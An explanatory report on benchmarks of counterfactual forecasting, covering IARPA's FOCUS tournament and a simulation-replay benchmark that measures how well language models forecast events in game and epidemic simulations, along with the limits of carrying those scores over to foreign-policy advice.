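Intelligence agencies make counterfactual claims whenever they review a failure. A review might conclude that analysts would have avoided the mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions, and the agency might then teach everyone to double-check. In 2017 IARPA, which had paid for the Good Judgment Project's tournament, started FOCUS, a programme to test such reasoning. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* acknowledges that there was little evidence that agencies usually drew the right lessons.

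FOCUS used computer simulations in place of history because researchers can rerun a simulation with one thing changed. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, held in 2019. In one of its four simulators, computer players competed at Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires. Forecasters read a "world report" on a finished game. One report took 57 pages to cover 500 turns of a game in which the Inca had become the strongest power. Forecasters had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The organisers had rerun the game many times with the river dry, so they knew how often each result followed.

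The forecasters could run 50 ordinary games to see how the simulation usually behaved. The rules did not let them make the counterfactual change themselves, read the program's code or use machine learning. Tetlock thought this left them about as ignorant as real analysts. But they knew far more in one respect, because they could see the entire board, while real analysts cannot see everything a foreign army is doing.

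A team of thirty superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year and came first. Its accuracy was 0.6 standard deviations better than that of the control group, students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University in Pennsylvania. The team won three of the five rounds of Civilization V and every round of the other simulations, which included a pandemic. The engineering firm Raytheon BBN came second, 0.37 standard deviations ahead of the students. Its team was made up of members of the public who had answered advertisements in Dayton, Ohio. *The “What If” Continuum*, by Charles River Analytics, describes the last team's process for reasoning about several possible paths. That team did about as well as the students.

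The superforecasters' win is the most direct evidence that a record on real events carries over to "what if" questions. Good Judgment had picked them for that record, though the team also included some people who had played Civilization. But people were not assigned to the teams at random, and the superforecasters also had better working methods than the students and long practice at using them. Raytheon BBN's volunteers had no forecasting record but followed eight steps that alternated between working alone and talking as a group, so their result suggests that method matters too. The firm had also screened them with intelligence and personality tests, which probably accounts for some of their lead.

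Subject knowledge helped less than one might expect. Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V very well forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well using simple statistical rules. Barbara Mellers said that the epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters on the simulated pandemic were "way off" in their own predictions. Tetlock's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that strong players have a trained instinct for the best move but none for moves they would never consider. If so, an AI adviser could be good at recommending a course of action but poor at judging what the alternatives would have led to.

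*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a later study within FOCUS, compared ways of combining people's answers. Teams of three spent 12 hours on 18 questions about simulated games. Each person analysed the causes, made a forecast, discussed it with the team and revised it. Including people's first forecasts in the team's answer along with the revised ones lowered its error by 0.0066, more than any other method. Giving more weight to the people who were most accurate about what had happened in the original game raised the error by 0.0019. These differences are small and come without margins of error, but they give a ministry no reason to assume that the people who know most about what happened are also the best judges of what would have happened.

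### Replaying a world 1,000 times

Ezra Karger, a superforecaster in FOCUS, would work out how often each outcome had occurred in his team's 50 practice games before reading a world report. He is now at the Forecasting Research Institute, where he helped build *ForecastBench-Sim*, which applies the same idea to language models. The June 2026 version used only Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The researchers copied a saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game continue. They scored the models against that single continuation, so luck in the game affected the scores.

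The November version removes most of that luck. The researchers

1. run a simulated world up to a chosen moment, the snapshot, and save its complete state;
2. write a report on the world's current state and its history so far;
3. give a model the report and ask for probabilities of later events;
4. restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers, and count how often each event happens;
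5. compare the model's probabilities with those frequencies.

If a plane crashes in 20 of the 1,000 replays of a simulated city, the true probability q of a crash is about 2%. The researchers score a model's forecast f by its squared distance from q, (f − q)². They call this the excess Brier score, which is the expected Brier score minus the part that comes from uncertainty about the future. A model that forecast a 10% chance of a crash has an excess of about (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064, whether or not a plane crashes in any particular replay.

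Replaying a simulated world many times largely solves the problem of scoring forecasts of rare events. In the real world, if the true chance of an attack is 1%, it takes about 390 independent questions to tell an adviser that says 1% from one that says 5%. In a simulation, 1,000 replays estimate a 1% chance with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a single question shows which forecast was closer. Establishing which adviser is usually closer still takes many questions, but a computer can replay one of the simulated cities 1,000 times in under two minutes.

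For events with a chance of 5% or less, the researchers use a version of the log score, also with the unavoidable part removed:

excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

If the true probability is 1%, the excess log score is 0.036 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.020 bits for a forecast of 0.1%. The excess Brier score would be about 20 times as large for the 5% forecast as for the 0.1% forecast, even though understating a danger tenfold is a serious mistake.

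### How 24 models did

The researchers tested the same 24 models in three simulators, comparing them in each with a simple baseline taken from the other simulated worlds.

| Simulator | What the models forecast | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, a city | Rare events in 15 cities | How often the events happen in the other cities | 16 of 24 |
| Freeciv, five rival civilisations | Later events in 8 games, after learning one true fact | How often the events happen in the other games, ignoring the fact | None of 24 |
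| Starsim, an epidemic | New infections in 4 regions after a vaccination campaign | Typical spread in the other regions, ignoring the vaccine | All 23 ranked |

Micropolis is the free release of the original SimCity. The researchers ran its cities without a mayor and asked models to forecast disasters and other changes up to ten game years ahead. Every model overestimated the rare events, which had an average true probability of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less. In the earlier example, moving a brigade to the border was justified only if the chance of attack was above 2%. If an adviser estimated a 1.5% risk at 5%, ministers who relied on it would move the brigade unnecessarily.

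Ministers could not correct a model's overestimates by lowering all its forecasts. In Freeciv, the models also greatly overestimated the chances of rare events, but on average they underestimated the chances of moderately likely ones. The models with the lowest forecasts did best on rare events but worse on the others.

In the Freeciv test of conditional forecasts, a model first estimated the probability of an event, such as one civilisation having more territory than another at turn 180. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again. They calculated the correct updated probability from the replays in which the fact was true. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

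The models were much worse at judging how far to move their forecasts. Suppose a fact raises the true chance of a war from 40% to 50%, and a model that started at 40% moves to 75%. It moved in the right direction, but its excess Brier score is 0.0625, compared with 0.01 if it had ignored the fact. On average, the models' forecasts were very slightly worse after learning a new fact than before, and only 7 of the 24 models improved.

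Poor conditional reasoning was probably not the main reason the models failed to beat a baseline that ignored the fact. Given the fact, the models had an excess Brier score of 0.119 (a typical error of about 34 percentage points), while the baseline scored 0.064 (about 25 points). A forecaster who knew the true probability without the fact, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015 (about 12 points). Most of the models' error therefore came from not knowing how such games usually go. The baseline drew on other games, as Karger's method had in FOCUS, while the models saw only one. No model beat the equivalent baseline on ordinary Freeciv questions with middling chances either.

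Only the epidemic simulation tests causal forecasts. A model told that a war has begun can also infer something about what led to it, so the Freeciv questions have the same confounding problem that made warnings look dangerous. In Starsim, the researchers impose a vaccination campaign and replay the same outbreak with and without it. Each region has 5,000 simulated people, and the models receive a report on the first 20 days of the outbreak. The campaign vaccinates 25%, 50% or 90% of the people on day 21, and the models forecast how many will catch the disease by days 40 and 60.

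All 23 models with complete answers beat the baseline that ignored the vaccine, but this took little more than knowing that vaccines reduce infections. More capable models generally did better. The rank correlation between forecasting accuracy and general capability was 0.67 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.85), where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers left out the vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the numbers in the report.

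The score also doesn't isolate the effect of the vaccination campaign. It measures how well a model forecast infections after vaccination, and those depend on both how fast the disease was spreading and how much the vaccine slowed it. Ministers deciding whether to issue a warning need to know the difference between the risk of attack with it and without it. A model could overestimate both risks by ten percentage points and still get the difference right, or make small errors in opposite directions and get the difference badly wrong. The researchers could use the replays to score the difference directly.

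These results probably understate what AI systems can do. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning level where they could, and otherwise with a small fixed budget. When they raised seven models by one level on 200 Freeciv questions, five improved, though all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. They tested no models later than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, and each model answered alone, without the search tools and combined forecasts that leading tournament bots use. The replays also start from the complete saved state, but the models saw only a summary of it, so a perfect score was impossible. The November paper has no human scores for comparison. The only human test was a June pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim*, in which ten people did about as well as a forecast that gives every possible answer equal probability.

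### From games to governments

The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that the simulations reveal something about real-world forecasting. The first is that models made a similar mistake in both settings. In Freeciv, they underestimated how much quantities such as the number of captured cities could grow. At most a quarter of outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile, the value it thinks has a 75% chance of not being exceeded, but 56% did in forecasts made 150 turns ahead. The researchers then gave 28 models records of measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile.

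The measles case shows that a fault found in a game can also appear in real data. It doesn't show that a model with a good score in the game forecasts measles well, and a ministry would need to know whether it does before using such scores to choose an adviser. The models also didn't have to forecast the effect of any action against measles. Forecasting growth over many weeks is also quite different from forecasting a neighbour's decision to attack.

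The second kind of evidence is that the benchmark ranks models in much the same order as some real-world tests. Its rank correlation is 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which scores forecasts on live market questions, but 0.37 with ForecastBench. More capable models tend to do better on almost every test, so two tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same skill. When the researchers controlled for general capability, the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25 respectively, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

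All three comparison tests score forecasts against what actually happened, so even a perfect correlation would leave counterfactual judgment untested. A model could score highest on all three without ever estimating what a policy would change.

Tetlock gave some reasons to expect skill in Civilization V to carry over to real politics. In both, causes interact and feed back on one another, some moves can't be undone, and chance plays a part. Wiblin added that people who forecast world events have to simplify them, perhaps into something not much more complicated than the game. Don Moore, a psychologist at Berkeley who worked on the Good Judgment Project, was more doubtful. His research suggested that people who overcome overconfidence on one subject don't necessarily overcome it on another.

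For a foreign ministry, the most important difference is that forecasters in Starsim are told how strong the intervention is. The prompt states that the vaccine cuts a vaccinated person's risk of infection by 95% per exposure and gives the share of people who will receive it, so the models only have to work out the consequences. Ministers considering a warning have no such figure, because they are asking how strongly the neighbour's leader will react. A good score in Starsim is therefore evidence that an adviser can trace the effects of a measure whose strength is known, such as a cut in oil exports of a given size. It is much weaker evidence that the adviser can predict the effects of threats and promises.

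The neighbour can also change its behaviour because it knows what the government is trying to do. It may treat a warning as a bluff, or attack sooner because it expects reinforcements. A virus does neither, and the computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules. The June paper acknowledges that skill against such players may not transfer to "adaptive, human-like adversaries". Replaying a war game between language models would add adaptive opponents, but the resulting frequencies would measure how language models respond to threats, and no one knows how closely that matches how governments respond.

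The games may also be too familiar, since Civilization and SimCity are decades old and the models' training data probably includes a good deal about them. The researchers propose hiding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can work them out from the report. That would bring the test closer to diplomacy, where an adviser has to infer from a government's past behaviour what it will tolerate.

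### Partial checks on real history

Natural experiments sometimes come close to replaying real history. In these, chance decides who receives a treatment, although nobody planned a trial. Economists have compared countries whose leaders died in assassination attempts with countries whose leaders survived them, because a few centimetres often made the difference. Researchers could study warnings in a similar way if illness forced some heads of government to cancel speeches threatening a neighbour. They could then compare what followed the speeches with what followed the cancellations.

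An AI adviser could forecast the result of a comparison between cases that differ by chance. If it did so before anyone had calculated the result, it could not be remembering a published study. But chance rarely decides the questions ministers care about most, and a leader's illness during a crisis may affect a neighbouring state's calculations in ways other than the one being studied.

Comparing similar cases is more widely possible. A researcher could look for pairs of crises that were alike in military balance, alliances and level of tension, where one government warned and the other stayed silent. An adviser that thinks warnings cut the risk of attack in a tense crisis from 40% to 30% should expect to see about that difference between the two groups. Detecting it with 80% power would take

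2.8² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 350

crises of each kind, and history probably doesn't contain 350 well-matched pairs. With 30 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 12 percentage points, larger than the effect itself. Such a comparison could expose an adviser that expected warnings to prevent nearly every attack, but not one that was wrong by ten points.

The two governments in a pair may also have acted differently for a reason no historian recorded, perhaps an intercepted message. The records also leave out some of the greatest successes, because there is no crisis to count when a private hint deters a neighbour before it moves any troops.

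Even where no comparison exists, researchers can test whether someone's counterfactual claims fit their other beliefs. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) call this a "silver" standard because no gold standard is available. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China and sorted American opinion into four schools by their views of China's intentions and capabilities. They then estimated the probability each school would assign to each of five possible futures, and how those probabilities would change if American policy had been different.

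The changes in the estimates were small. The school most worried about China would put the chance that China lashes out militarily within ten years at 39%, or 32% if the United States had consistently pressed Taiwan to prepare its defences. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which many experts think distracted Washington from Asia, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by three percentage points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that many supposed turning points changed little. Steinberg had reached much the same view after reviewing the decisions one by one.

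The exercise measures what experts believe, and all four schools could share the same mistake. Scoblic and colleagues also estimated the probabilities themselves from what the experts had said and written, so some of the stability may come from the researchers' interpretations. The method would suit an AI adviser better than it suited the experts, because an AI adviser can state its own probabilities for every version of the past. If the adviser calls last year's warning decisive but gives the same chance of attack next year whether or not the government had issued the warning, ministers should ask what effect it thinks the warning had.
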